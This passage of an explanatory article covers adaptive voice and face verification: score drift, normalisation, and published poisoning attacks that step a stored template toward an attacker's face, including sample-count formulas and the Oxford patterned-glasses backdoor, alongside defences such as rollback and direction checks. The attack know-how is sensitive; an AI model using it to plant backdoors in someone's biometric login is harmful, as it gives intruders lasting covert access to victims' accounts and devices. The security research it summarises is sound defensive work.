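The order of the recordings matters too. A system that updates after each call makes its first choices with its weakest model and can't revise them. A system that works on a batch can compare the recordings with one another before it updates the model, so it can notice one that differs from the rest.

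A bank must decide whether to let a caller in while the caller waits, so it can't collect a batch of calls first. It could check each caller against the existing model and update that model later from several calls at once. But if a customer calls once a month, collecting even four recordings takes months, and her model becomes outdated in the meantime. A batch also wouldn't help much if an impostor had made most of the calls in it, because the customer's own recordings would then stand out.

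### Scores that drift as models adapt

Updating call by call creates another problem for both fixed thresholds and confidence weights, because a model's scores change as it learns from more speech. In the Nuance tests described earlier, Mirghafori and Heck saw the false acceptance rate at a fixed threshold nearly quadruple over eight rounds.

In Hansen and colleagues' tests on the 2004 data, the threshold that minimised NIST's cost function was 2.69 for models built from ten seconds of speech, 2.78 for one conversation and 5.76 for eight. A model that starts with one conversation and learns from seven more may therefore need its threshold roughly doubled. If the threshold stays the same, the system will accept more impostors and update the model with more of their speech.

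The Nuance weight makes this worse, because it depends on the distance between the score and the threshold. If adaptation raises an impostor's score from b to 2b above the threshold, the weight rises from 0.39 to 0.86, although the impostor sounds no more like the customer than before.

One remedy, called T-norm, is to compare the new recording with the models of a few hundred other speakers as well as the customer's. The system subtracts the average score from the other models from the customer's score, then divides by the standard deviation of those other scores, which measures how widely they spread. If the recording scores 0.62 against the customer's model and averages 0.30 against the others, with a standard deviation of 0.08, the normalised score is 4.

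This works well only if all the models are alike, but an adapted model is built from more speech than the unadapted ones. According to Shum and colleagues, Yin, Rose and Kenny (2007), in *A Joint Factor Analysis Approach to Progressive Model Adaptation*, introduced an adaptive T-norm to counter the resulting drift. It compares the customer's model with other adapted models. The method helped but required a lot of extra computing.

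Shum and colleagues found a simpler solution. Instead of merging accepted recordings into one model, their system stored a separate list of numbers for each. It compared a new recording with every stored one, normalised each score and took the average:

score = (1 / number of stored recordings) × sum of the normalised scores

Every comparison is between two single recordings, so the scale of the scores doesn't depend on how many recordings the system has stored. The researchers could therefore use one fixed threshold, taken from the 2006 evaluation, for both access and updates. They also tried a version of the cosine score with built-in normalisation, so nothing needed recalculating after an update.

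On the women's recordings from NIST's 2008 evaluation, this last version lowered the EER from 5.21% to 4.83% with whole conversations and from 15.83% to 15.42% with ten seconds of speech. The gains are small, but unlike in Hansen and colleagues' experiment, adaptation did not make the short-speech models worse. The two experiments used different data and different lengths of test recording, so the separate storage may not fully explain the difference.

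Separate storage is also useful if the system accepts an impostor. Shum and colleagues point out that the system could later review the stored recordings and discard those it had wrongly accepted, which is hard to do once they have been averaged together. They also tried weighting each stored recording by its similarity to the original enrolment, the only recording certain to come from the customer. An impostor can't shift that reference point, however many times the system accepts them. But a customer's recent recordings would count for less as her voice changed from how it sounded at enrolment, and adaptation is meant to follow such changes. The researchers found no significant improvement from this weighting.

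## How many accepted samples it takes to replace a template: the Cagliari face study

The impostors in the speech experiments were ordinary speakers who did nothing to exploit the update. An attacker who knows how a system updates its templates can prepare a series of samples, each close enough to the current template for the system to learn from it, and each pulling the template a little further in the same direction. In *Poisoning Adaptive Biometric Systems*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) calculated how many samples it would take to replace a template this way and simulated the attack on a face verification system at the University of Cagliari in Italy.

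In the study's scenario, the attacker claims the victim's identity and holds printed pictures of faces up to the camera. The first picture looks almost exactly like the victim, and each later one looks slightly more like the attacker. Once the template has moved far enough, the attacker no longer needs the pictures, because the system accepts the attacker's own face as the victim's.

### How far one sample can move a template

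The Cagliari system turns each face image into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in a space with many dimensions. A customer's template is the average of n enrolment images. The system scores a new image by its distance from the template:

score = 1 / (1 + distance)

An image identical to the template scores 1, and the score falls towards 0 as the distance from the template grows. The update threshold therefore sets a maximum distance, d, within which the system learns from an image. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, d is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25. The threshold for access is lower, so it allows a greater distance.

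When an image qualifies, the system updates the template:

new template = old template + (new image − old template) / n

So an image at distance d moves the template by d/n. The researchers compared two versions of this rule. With a fixed window, n stays the same, so every new image has the same weight, as in the 10% updates that Sholokhov and colleagues tested. If the system keeps every image it learns from, n rises by one each time, as in PICASSO, so each new image has less weight than the last.

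The attacker wants each image to move the template as far as possible towards their own face. The best choice is a point on the straight line from the template to the attacker's face, exactly d from the template. An image further away than d changes nothing, and one off the line moves the template partly in another direction. After each update, the template is a little closer to the attacker's face, and the attacker chooses the next image in the same way.

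### Counting the samples

Let D be the distance from the victim's original template to the average of the attacker's own face images. With a fixed window, every image moves the template by d/n, so covering the whole distance takes

samples needed = D / (d/n) = nD/d

If the system keeps everything, the first image moves the template by d/(n + 1), the second by d/(n + 2), and so on. After i images, the template has moved by

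d × [1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i)]

The sum in brackets is always smaller than ln(1 + i/n), where ln is the natural logarithm. To reach the attacker's face, d × ln(1 + i/n) must therefore be at least D, which gives

samples needed ≥ n(exp(D/d) − 1)

In the published paper, both formulas have the symbol for the update threshold where d belongs, but the derivation requires the distance.

Suppose the customer enrolled with ten images and the attacker's face is three times as far away as the update threshold allows, so n = 10 and D = 3d. With a fixed window, the attacker needs 30 samples. If the system keeps every sample, the attacker needs at least 10 × (e³ − 1), or 191. Adding up the individual steps gives an exact count of 201.

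| Distance the template has to move | Samples, fixed window | Samples, keeping everything (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5d | 5 | 7 |
| d | 10 | 18 |
| 2d | 20 | 64 |
| 3d | 30 | 191 |

Keeping every accepted sample offers much less protection over short distances, and an attacker rarely has to move the template all the way to their own face. The system lets the attacker in as soon as their face is within the access distance of the template. If that distance were 1.5d, an attacker starting 3d away would have to move the template only 1.5d, which would take 15 samples with a fixed window and at least 35 if the system kept every sample.

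The formulas come from computer security. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, trace the problem to the design of software that detects viruses and network intrusions. A simple detector averages past traffic and flags anything too far from the average. Nelson and Joseph analysed such a detector in 2006, assuming that it kept all its data, and found that the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance the average has to be moved. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, showed that the effort grows only in proportion to that distance if the detector uses a fixed window, meaning that it keeps a limited number of samples. They considered the fixed window more realistic, because a detector that keeps all its data adjusts poorly when normal traffic changes.

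A longer version, *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), examines whether it matters which old sample the detector discards to make room for a new one. Discarding the oldest or a random one was no safer. Discarding the stored sample most similar to the new one looked more promising because it preserves variety, but in tests on real web requests it only halved the attack's speed. The detector started with 250 requests, and none of the 20 kinds of attack needed more than about 88 crafted ones.

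### The attack on 40 people

Biggio and colleagues collected 60 webcam images of each of 40 people, in two sessions about two weeks apart, with varied lighting and expressions. Ten images of each person formed the template, another ten helped set the thresholds, and the remaining 40 were used for testing. The system used principal component analysis, an old method that describes each face as an average face plus a weighted mix of standard patterns of variation.

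The researchers set each customer's access threshold to let in about 1% of impostor images. They made the update threshold strict enough to exclude every impostor image in the data used to set it. Even before the attack, the system refused several customers more than half the time.

They then simulated the attack for all 1,560 pairs of attacker and victim. With the fixed window, most attackers needed 10 to 20 images to replace the template completely. By the formula, these attackers' faces were only one to two update distances from the victims' templates.

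An attacker often couldn't make more than ten attempts without getting caught, so the researchers also measured the damage after five and ten images. After five, the false acceptance rate for the attacker's own face had risen from about 1% to between 10% and 20%, depending on the victim. After ten, it was close to 50% for most victims. The victims would have noticed little at first, since the system accepted them almost as often after five attack images as before. After ten, it accepted most of them much less often, and accepted the attackers more often than the victims.

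Keeping every image made complete replacement much slower, but the false acceptance rate still rose significantly after a few attack images, because the first steps are not much smaller than with a fixed window. Five attack images move the template by 0.5d with a fixed window and by 0.39d if the system keeps everything. Ten images move it by d and 0.67d. The number of images needed grows exponentially if the system keeps everything, but this makes a large difference only later in the attack. Templates built from five images instead of ten had almost the same false acceptance rates after half as many attack images, as both formulas predict.

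Unlike in PICASSO's protocol P2, the check on updates stayed on, and each image passed because the attacker had designed it to pass.

### Why the strict update threshold didn't help

In the test without an attack, the update threshold was so strict that the system never updated most customers' templates. Those customers gained nothing from adaptation, but the crafted images could still change their templates.

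The likely reason is that a genuine photograph differs from the template in many ways at once, including lighting, expression and head position, which all add to the distance. A crafted image starts from the template and departs from it in only one direction, so it can stay closer than a real photograph of the customer. The researchers had also set the threshold using photographs of people who weren't trying to deceive the system. None of those photographs got through, but that doesn't guarantee that the threshold will stop crafted images.

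Strict update thresholds are nevertheless a common precaution. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) set out to explain why adaptation can work even when the update threshold excludes all known impostors. An even stricter threshold would slow the attack. In the example with n = 10 and D = 3d, halving d raises the number of samples the attack needs from 30 to 60 with a fixed window, and from at least 191 to at least 4,025 if the system keeps every accepted sample. But in the Cagliari system, a stricter threshold would also have blocked some of the few genuine updates that remained.

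### When genuine samples pull the template back

The Cagliari simulation assumed that the system learned only from the attacker's images while the attack lasted. In normal use, a customer's own images might also qualify and pull the template back. Kloft and Laskov worked out the effect for a fixed window. Let p be the attacker's share of the samples that the system learns from. Each attack sample pushes the template away by d/n, and each genuine sample pulls it back, on average, by 1/n of the distance it has drifted. The two effects balance when

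p × d = (1 − p) × drift

which gives

drift = d × p / (1 − p)

On average, the template never drifts further than this, however long the attack continues. An attacker who supplies 10% of the samples can move it by only 0.11d, and one who supplies half can move it by d. Moving it by 3d takes 75% of the samples. This limit is a stronger protection than keeping every sample, which slows the attack but doesn't stop it.

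Kloft and Laskov tested the limit using web traffic. For one attack, they calculated that the attacker would have to supply 15.2% of the traffic. In the simulation, the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

The limit holds only if the system keeps learning from genuine samples. For most customers in Cagliari it learned from none, so the attacker would have supplied every update and there would have been no limit. A very strict update threshold can therefore make a template easier to replace, because it rejects the genuine samples that would correct it. Customers who rarely use the system face a similar risk because they supply few genuine samples.

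Genuine samples can also stop qualifying as the template drifts away from them. Kloft and Laskov proposed returning the detector to a safe earlier state and suspending updates whenever it raised too many false alarms. A face or voice verification system could similarly suspend updates when it starts refusing the customer. In the Cagliari study, that warning would have come late, because five attack images raised the attacker's chance of getting in at least tenfold while hardly changing the victim's. The system would also need a way to confirm that the person it was refusing was the real customer.

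### Adaptability against security

Biggio and colleagues concluded that designers have to trade adaptability against security, because the updates that follow a customer's changes most closely are also the easiest to exploit. With a fixed window, a larger n slows both adaptation and attacks. Suppose a customer's appearance changes slightly, and all her new images still qualify for updates. The template moves halfway to her new appearance after seven images if n = 10, and after 69 if n = 100. The larger window also raises the number of attack samples needed in the earlier example from 30 to 300.

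This comparison counts samples but ignores time. A face usually changes over months or years, while an attacker may present a dozen pictures in an afternoon. Limiting how much a template can change in a week might therefore hinder an attacker without inconveniencing customers much, though it would also delay adaptation to a new beard or new glasses.

### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in the 2012 study knew the victim's template, both thresholds, the update rule and how the system turned images into numbers. Security researchers often assume this much knowledge, because a system's security shouldn't depend on keeping its workings secret. But obtaining a particular customer's stored template is much harder than learning how a product works.

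Biggio, Didaci and colleagues relaxed several of these conditions in *Poisoning attacks to compromise face templates* (2013). They found that the attack could also succeed when the system stored several templates per customer, when it compared faces by other methods, and when the attacker had a more realistic amount of knowledge.

*Pattern Recognition Systems under Attack* (Roli, Biggio and Fumera, 2013) describes an attacker who knows how the system works but doesn't have the victim's template, and so starts from a similar photograph of the victim, perhaps from a social network. In the paper's example, the template was the average of the five most recent images that had qualified for an update, and the attack took 14 images. An attacker with full knowledge needed fewer. In both cases, the attacker had a high chance of getting in after about half the images.

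The example assumes that the photograph scores high enough for the system to learn from it. That could be the hardest part, because the 2012 system learned from hardly any of its customers' own photographs. An attacker might have to try many pictures, and the failed attempts could reveal the attack.

Roli and colleagues note that storing several templates makes the system less likely to lock the victim out. This is better for the victim, but it also means fewer complaints to alert the operator.

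The old face recognition method probably made the attack easier. If a system separates people more clearly, D is larger relative to d, and the attacker needs more samples. Principal component analysis also makes it simple to turn a chosen point back into a picture of a face. This is harder with a neural network, although *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) later described a similar attack on neural face recognition. Printing and photographing a picture would change it slightly, so a real attacker would have to stay a little inside the update distance and would need more pictures than the formulas give.

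### Detecting a steady drift

Genuine images vary in different directions, while an attack keeps pushing the template the same way. Russu's doctoral thesis from Cagliari, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), describes a defence based on this difference. After each update, the system compares the template with the version from a set number of updates earlier. If the template has moved too far, the system restores the earlier version (a rollback) and can alert an administrator. In a simulation with one attacker and one victim, the defence detected the attack after four images.

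An attacker can avoid detection by choosing images closer to the template, but then needs more of them. If the limit allows half the movement of a full-strength attack, the attacker has to halve each step and needs 60 samples instead of 30. Nuance's confidence weights would have a similar effect, because the attacker would have to choose samples that score higher and lie closer to the template.

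## Phones that keep learning their owner, and the Oxford attack on such updates

Many people own a device with a self-updating template. An iPhone can update its record of the owner's face after an ordinary unlock, without prompting the owner. Researchers at Oxford tested whether an attacker could use such updates to add a second face to the template without the owner noticing.

### What phones and laptops learn from

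Apple's voice assistant, Siri, wakes when it hears a trigger phrase, and a speaker model keeps it from waking for other people. In *Personalized Hey Siri* (2018), Apple described how the phone built this model. The owner said five set phrases at enrolment, and the phone stored an embedding of each. It compared every later "Hey Siri" with all the stored embeddings by cosine similarity. If the average score passed a threshold, the phone woke and added the new embedding to the profile, until the profile held 40.

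Apple's engineers warned that if the phone accepted enough impostors early on, it might start rejecting its owner, accepting other people, or both. In their test, the most accurate network accepted 3.2% of impostors and refused 5.2% of genuine requests. At those rates, if a housemate said "Hey Siri" near the phone as often as the owner did, about one of the 35 embeddings added after enrolment would be the housemate's. If that embedding were added first, it would make up 17% of the profile at first and 2.5% once the profile was full. The profile then stopped growing, so further use wouldn't dilute it any more.

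The engineers hoped eventually to drop the guided enrolment and let the profile grow from nothing. That would save the owner a minute, but it would remove the only phrases the phone could be fairly sure were the owner's. Apple kept guided enrolment in its later design for iOS 17, with five new phrases. Its account of that design doesn't include adding accepted requests to the profile, so the profile may no longer grow.

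Apple's *Facial matching security* describes two ways that Face ID, the company's face recognition system, updates. After a successful match, Face ID may keep the new data if their quality is good enough. After a near miss, it updates only if the user immediately enters the passcode, in which case it takes another capture and adds that to the template. In both cases the added data expire after a limited number of matches, which Apple doesn't specify. Data from a near miss also expire if the user stops matching them.

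The first route is unsupervised adaptation and the second is supervised. The second also reverses the usual order of the thresholds, because a face too unlike the template to unlock the phone can still be similar enough to update the template. This lets the phone follow an abrupt change, such as a shaved beard, that unsupervised adaptation would miss. But entering the passcode doesn't prove that someone is the owner, so the phone can learn the face of a brother who knows it.

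Apple's other biometric systems also learn from use. Touch ID extends its map of a fingerprint as it finds new overlapping areas, and Optic ID, the Vision Pro headset's iris scanner, updates its template after each successful match, according to Apple's *Biometric security*.

Microsoft lets the user decide when to update. In Windows Hello, the sign-in system for Windows computers, a user whom the camera often fails to recognise can choose "Improve recognition" to add another face template, according to Microsoft's *Windows Hello common issues and troubleshooting tips*. Lovisotto and colleagues describe this as supervised updating because Windows asks for the PIN or password first. The PIN also protects the initial enrolment, as University of Missouri System's *Setting Up Facial Recognition (Windows Hello for Business)* shows. A stranger whom the camera wrongly accepts once can't add a face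 this way without the PIN. However, the owner has to notice the recognition problem and fix it.

### Relatives who could unlock a phone

Soon after Apple released the iPhone X, its first phone with Face ID, in November 2017, videos appeared of people unlocking relatives' phones. Face ID's updates could explain this, but so could family resemblance. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* warns that false matches are more likely for twins, siblings who look alike, and children under 13.

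In one well-documented case, MacRumors (2017) reported that ten-year-old Ammar Malik unlocked his mother's iPhone X at his first glance, just after she had set it up. His parents said that nobody had entered the passcode after a failed attempt, so the phone hadn't learned his face that way. When his mother enrolled again, the phone stopped accepting him. A few hours later she enrolled once more, in the same night-time indoor lighting as the first time, and he could get in again, so the lighting at enrolment seems to have mattered. The first unlock came from his resemblance to her, not from updates, but updates may have made later unlocks easier, since Face ID can also learn from successful matches.

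Two brothers provided better evidence of learning. Their phone at first rejected the brother who hadn't enrolled, but later accepted his face after he had entered the passcode several times. Rene Ritchie argued in iMore's *No, siblings aren't 'fooling' Face ID* (2017) that the brother had trained the phone. The sequence fits Apple's near-miss rule well, but it wasn't a controlled test. For that, the brothers would have had to reset Face ID and check that repeated attempts without the passcode kept failing.

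In a third case, a woman in Nanjing returned an iPhone X because a colleague could unlock it, then found that the colleague could unlock the replacement too, Zhuang reported in *Chinese woman offered refund after facial recognition allows colleague to unlock iPhone*. The shop thought the first phone's camera might be faulty. HuffPost's *Woman In China Says Colleague’s Face Was Able To Unlock Her iPhone* reported that an Apple spokesman suspected both women had used the phones during "passcode training" but couldn't confirm it.

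When the Vietnamese security company Bkav tested a mask against Face ID, it enrolled the owner afresh and held up the mask immediately, so that the phone had no time to learn from the mask. The same test with a relative would help to show whether the phone accepts the relative because the two faces are alike or because it has learned the relative's face.

Ritchie also argued that learning hardly matters in such cases, because anyone with the passcode already has full access to the phone. That is true while the passcode stays the same, but an owner who falls out with a brother may change it and assume this shuts him out. Apple lists expiry and a Face ID reset as ways of removing the added data, but not a passcode change.

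### Getting in without shutting the owner out

The Cagliari attack pulled the template towards the attacker until it no longer fitted the victim. A phone owner locked out this way would enrol again, and the attacker would lose access. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore designed an attack that leaves the owner's access intact. They called it a biometric backdoor, a hidden way in that the attacker can use for a long time.

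Their attacker also has less access and information. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and can stand in front of the camera, but can't feed images into the sensor digitally. The attacker doesn't know the stored template or exactly how similar a sample must be to pass, but in the main experiment does know the neural network and the update rule. Every failure carries a risk, since Face ID, for example, requires the passcode after five failed attempts.

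Lovisotto and colleagues ruled out printed pictures like those in the Cagliari study. They argue that if the camera accepts printed faces, an attacker can unlock the phone with a picture of the victim at any time and has no reason to change the template.

Their attacker instead wears glasses with a coloured pattern that changes how the network represents the face. This produces an intermediate sample, whose list of numbers lies between those for the attacker's face and the victim's. The first sample has to be close enough to the victim's template to pass. Once the system has stored it, the template covers slightly more of the range between the two faces, so the next sample can be closer to the attacker's real face. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

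The study used the same threshold for access and updates, so the first accepted sample already unlocks the device. The attacker continues so they can get in later without the disguise. This extra work would be pointless for a thief who needs the phone once, but it would make more sense for a partner or colleague who wants to read someone's messages for months.

### Success when the attacker knows the network

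Lovisotto and colleagues simulated the attack with photographs of 500 people from VGGFace2, a public collection. They used 100 people to set the thresholds and divided the other 400 into attackers and victims, then drew 1,000 attacker-victim pairs at random. Ten photographs formed each victim's template, and the system kept every sample it accepted.

The researchers tested three neural networks and several ways of comparing a face with the template. They set each threshold at the EER, which ranged from 0.9% to 3.0%. An attack succeeded once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The table gives the share of pairs where the attack succeeded, counting failed attempts and giving all stored samples equal weight.

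| Network and comparison | After 1 attempt | After 3 attempts | After 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, average of stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| VGG16, average | 4% | 19% | 85% |
| ResNet-50, average | 2% | 20% | 97% |
| FaceNet, closest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |
| VGG16, closest | 61% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, closest | 38% | 95% | 96% |

Attacks on a third method, which learns a boundary around the stored samples, succeeded 81% to 94% of the time within ten attempts. The researchers also tried giving recent samples more weight, as a designer might do to keep up with a changing face. For systems that compared faces with the average, this raised the attack's success rate after three attempts from 9–20% to 55–86%. In every combination, more than 70% of attacks succeeded within ten attempts.

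The attacker practised on other people's templates to estimate how close a sample had to be to pass. About four in five of the samples chosen this way were accepted when used against the real victim. Practising on only ten pairs of people was enough, but the attacker needed a copy of the recognition system that they could query freely, without penalties for failure.

The victims had little reason to suspect anything, because the system refused them almost as rarely as before. By contrast, in the 2013 study by Biggio and colleagues, the system refused the victim more than 40% of the time after five attack images and more than 90% after ten, according to Lovisotto and colleagues. They attribute the difference mainly to starting their templates with ten images instead of five and never discarding the owner's original images to make room for new ones.

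This also weakens one of the earlier defences. Kloft and Laskov had suggested suspending updates when a system rejects too many genuine inputs, but the Oxford attack hardly increases those rejections.

### Why one stored sample can be enough

The attack was much faster when the system compared a face with the closest stored sample instead of an average of the samples. A newly stored sample is only one of eleven, so it moves the average slightly. But a system that uses the closest sample will accept any face near enough to the new one, even a face that resembles none of the owner's photographs.

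Suppose the system accepts faces up to a distance d, the owner's samples all lie at about the same point, and the attacker's face is 1.8d away. The attacker gets a sample accepted at distance d, in the direction of the attacker's face. If the system matches against the closest stored sample, the attacker's face now passes, because it is only 0.8d from that sample. If the system instead matches against the average of ten stored samples, the accepted sample moves that average by only d/11. The average has to move 0.8d before the attacker's face passes, which takes 13 samples by the counting rule for systems that keep every sample.

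The gap grows with distance. An attacker 3d away needs only two intermediate samples, at d and 2d, if the system matches against the closest stored sample, but more than 60 if it matches against an average. These counts won't match the experiment exactly, because real faces don't lie on a straight line and the glasses give only rough control.

Closest-sample matching is also ideal for an attacker who wants to go unnoticed by the owner. Adding a sample can't increase the distance between the owner's face and the closest stored sample, so the attack can't make the owner less likely to get in. If the system averages the samples instead, each attack sample moves the template slightly away from the owner.

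A designer might still prefer closest-sample matching because it suits people whose appearance varies. Someone who sometimes wears glasses may look quite unlike the average of their face with and without them. Microsoft's *Windows Hello face authentication* recommends additional enrolments for such people and describes the profile as a collection of representations. Such a collection is much safer when each addition requires a PIN.

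Hey Siri's original design was closer to an average, because taking the mean of 40 cosine scores amounts to comparing the new phrase with the average of the stored embeddings, after all are scaled to the same length. So one impostor's phrase would have had limited influence, except soon after enrolment.

### When the attacker doesn't know the network

An attacker usually can't inspect the neural network inside someone else's phone. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore tested samples prepared on one network against another. The success rate after ten attempts fell to about 15% on average, ranging from 5% to 30% depending on the pair of networks and the comparison method.

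For 85% of the pairs of people, the attack failed at the start because the attacker couldn't produce a sample that the unfamiliar network would accept. For only 2%, the system accepted samples but ten attempts weren't enough for the attack to succeed. The main protection was therefore the ordinary acceptance test. Once a sample passed it, the updates usually let the attack succeed.

The success rate on a real phone may be lower than even 15%, because the attacker in the experiment could still practise on the target system to learn how close samples had to be. But Lovisotto and colleagues didn't use the best available methods for making samples that work across networks, and they expected better methods to raise the rate.

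### From photographs to a real phone

The experiment doesn't show that the attack works on an iPhone. The researchers added the glasses to photographs by computer, and nobody wore them in front of a sensor. Face ID also measures depth and infrared light, which ordinary photographs don't record, and uses a separate network to detect masks and other spoofs.

The acceptance tests also differ. Apple says a random person has less than a one in a million chance of unlocking someone else's phone with Face ID. The most accurate system in the Oxford study accepted 0.9% of impostors, or about 9,000 in a million. At a stricter threshold, the attacker's first sample would have to resemble the victim more closely, and each later step would be smaller.

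Face ID also discards added data after a limited number of matches, whereas the Oxford system kept its samples for good. The owner's normal use might therefore remove an attacker's sample. But if the phone accepts the attacker before then, it may store new data from that match. Whether this could keep the backdoor open depends on details that Apple doesn't publish.

Lovisotto and colleagues presented the work at a security conference in 2020 and released their code, so others can repeat the simulation. Apple still uses the kind of updating they attacked. According to its January 2026 security guide, Face ID learns from successful matches, and the rule for near misses is almost the same as the one MacRumors quoted in 2017. A twin's report from 2025, *Face ID recognizes twin brother's features and unlocks my iPhone*, shows that false matches still occur, but nobody established whether the phone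 had learned the brother's face or had accepted it from the start. Neither the guide nor the twin's report includes a test of the Oxford attack on a phone.

### Looking for updates that keep moving in one direction

The defence from Cagliari restores an earlier template when the current one has moved too far. Lovisotto and colleagues argue that this would also block genuine changes. For example, photographs of a man with a moustache can cluster away from his other photographs. They propose checking the direction of the updates instead.

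For each new sample, the system calculates the difference between the sample and the owner's average. It then measures the cosine similarity between the differences for two consecutive samples. A value near 1 means that both samples lie in nearly the same direction from the average. Attack samples do this because they all lead towards the attacker's face, while genuine samples should scatter more. If the similarity is too high, the system removes the samples.

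The researchers compared attack samples with more than 1.1 million genuine ones to find out how often the detector would block genuine updates. They grouped the genuine photographs by features that, like an attack, might push the template in a constant direction. The next table gives the detector's equal error rate (EER), at which the share of attacks it misses equals the share of genuine updates it flags.

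| Genuine photographs grouped by | FaceNet | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 6.8% | 7.1% | 4.5% |
| Facial hair | 7.6% | 7.1% | 4.8% |
| Head position | 6.3% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| Glasses | 14.3% | 14.6% | 11.3% |
| All of these | 7.7% | 7.9% | 5.4% |

The researchers put the equal error rate (EER) at 7–14%. Glasses were the hardest case, especially sunglasses, which moved every photograph in much the same direction. They suggest that the training data included too few sunglasses for the networks to learn to ignore them.

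With the threshold set at the EER for all the photographs, the detector caught more than 99% of attacks at the second sample, when the system accepted fewer than 6% of the attacker's photographs without glasses. The detection rate is higher than one would expect from the EERs, presumably because the first two samples of an attack are more alike than later ones.

The 6% figure comes from systems that compare faces with an average. In systems that compare them with the closest stored sample, 38% to 61% of attacks succeeded after one attempt. A detector that needs two samples can remove the backdoor afterwards, but it can't prevent the attacker from using the backdoor before then.

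A false alarm does the owner little harm if the phone only discards the update. If a phone stored ten new samples a day, a false alarm rate of 7.7% would remove about five genuine ones a week. But the losses would fall mainly on people with new glasses, who need the updates most. False alarms might also be more common on a phone than in the experiment, which put each group's photographs in random order. Consecutive unlocks often happen in the same room and lighting, so genuine samples may be more alike.

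The order of samples could also help an attacker. In the experiment, attack samples followed one another directly. Apple notes that people often unlock their devices more than a hundred times a day, so the owner's samples would usually come between an attacker's visits. A detector that compares only consecutive samples could miss the direction that the attack samples share. Comparing each new sample with several earlier ones might restore the protection, but it would also make the system more likely to mistake a harmless change, such as new sunglasses, for an attack.

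## Does adaptation make voice verification more or less secure?

Supporters of adaptation argue that an outdated speaker model is a security problem, because a bank that keeps refusing its own customers will eventually loosen its checks. Critics reply that a system shouldn't learn from a caller whose identity it can't confirm.

### The case for updating

The first argument for adaptation is that voices and telephones change considerably. Farrell, in Speech Technology Magazine, cites an experiment he and a colleague published in 1998, in which the error rate tripled when six months passed between enrolment and verification. He adds that ageing affects only some customers. DeFazio's *Adapting for age* reports that Pindrop, a US company that sells caller authentication, studied 122 people over two years and found that the equal error rate almost doubled. Elie Khoury, who led the study, also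 tested recordings of Barack Obama from 2009 to 2017. American Banker's *Voice recognition's surprise pitfall* reports that, at the strict thresholds banks use, most systems would have started refusing him after two years. Updating the model removed much of the effect.

Nuance, for years the main supplier to banks, disputed that ageing was much of a problem. Its director of product strategy, Brett Beranek, told American Banker that an adult's voice varies more between morning and afternoon than over ten years. As evidence, Nuance enrolled Arnold Schwarzenegger's voice from a 2015 interview, and its software recognised him in a film from 1977. A few successful matches with actors can't show how often a system would refuse ordinary customers. Independent experiments have found that the equal error rate (EER) rises with ageing, by as little as a third over ten years and as much as 80% over three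 years.

If Nuance is right about ageing, adaptation has less to correct in adults. Beranek's better argument, in Speech Technology's *Nuance Upgrades Voice Biometrics Solution*, is that later calls can repair the voiceprint of someone who enrolled with a cold or in a noisy room and would otherwise fail verification more often than other customers.

The next step in the argument is that refusals weaken security. A bank that can't match a customer's voice may fall back on personal questions, which a fraudster might be able to answer. Refusals also drive customers away. *DRN-5929733*, a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service in early 2026, describes a customer of first direct, part of HSBC, who failed Voice ID on a call with poor reception. He distrusted the questions that staff asked instead, ended the call and changed banks. Adaptation might not have helped him, because the failure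 appeared to be a single incident on a bad line. It is plausible that refusals lead banks to lower their thresholds, but this case doesn't show how often that happens, and good published evidence is lacking.

There is much better evidence that adapted models make fewer errors on average. In tests by Heck and Mirghafori, for example, adaptation cut the EER by more than half. But those models received eight new recordings each, and many customers rarely call. Pindrop told American Banker that nearly half of call-centre users phone their bank only once every eight months. By then a customer's voice or telephone may have changed so much that the call scores too low to update the model. Adaptation therefore works best for frequent callers, whose models would also be the easiest to keep current by other means, such as asking them to enrol again.

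### The case against

The people who warn about adaptation often recommend it too. Khoury told DeFazio that updating a model with every new recording is "risky if someone is able to attack the system and compromise it". Farrell wrote that learning from the wrong person can have a "dramatically negative impact". They object to careless updating, especially when the voice is the only evidence of identity.

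When an adaptive system accepts an impostor, the damage can last. In the PICASSO experiment, five accepted recordings from one impostor more than doubled the equal error rate, and five genuine calls afterward didn't fully repair the models.

Critics also argue that accepting an impostor once makes the system more likely to accept them again, and that the customer may not notice. The clearest evidence on both points comes from the Cagliari and Oxford experiments, which used faces, not voices.

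A customer would probably notice missing money, and the bank could then delete her voiceprint. A corrupted voiceprint is more useful to an impostor who steals nothing at first, such as a relative who calls only to hear the balance. If the system occasionally refused the customer, she might blame a cold.

Nuance said its software adapted a voiceprint after each successful authentication "without compromising security", but it offered no test of this claim. Its technical document *Print profiles* describes some safeguards in the Gatekeeper system. Gatekeeper can automatically add speech to a new voiceprint after a live session if it has judged both the voice and the session authentic. An operator can set a minimum delay before the update and a watchlist of known fraudsters. The system can also lock a voiceprint after several consecutive mismatches, which limits repeated guessing.

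The watchlist wouldn't stop a relative or a first-time fraudster. Requiring a pass before the update adds no protection against an impostor who has already passed the voice check. This feature is also meant mainly for voiceprints built from very little speech. Those can improve the most with new recordings, but they were the most vulnerable in the experiments by Fredouille and colleagues and by Hansen and colleagues.

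### Average error and the risk to one customer

Supporters of adaptation usually cite a fall in the average error rate, while critics worry about what happens to an account after an impostor gets in. A system can improve in the first respect while getting worse in the second. Van Leeuwen (2003) argued that the curve of false acceptances against false rejections is a good guide to a system's quality but not enough to judge its security. Mirghafori and Heck likewise thought a low overall error rate was not enough if the system worked very badly for some users.

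One proposal is to calculate a separate threshold for each customer and store it with her model. This can make error rates more similar across customers. However, a threshold chosen to exclude impostors in general may not exclude an impostor whose speech is already in the model.

A calculation with assumed figures shows how much a corrupted model could matter. If an impostor has a probability p of being accepted on each call, and the calls are independent, then over n calls

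chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

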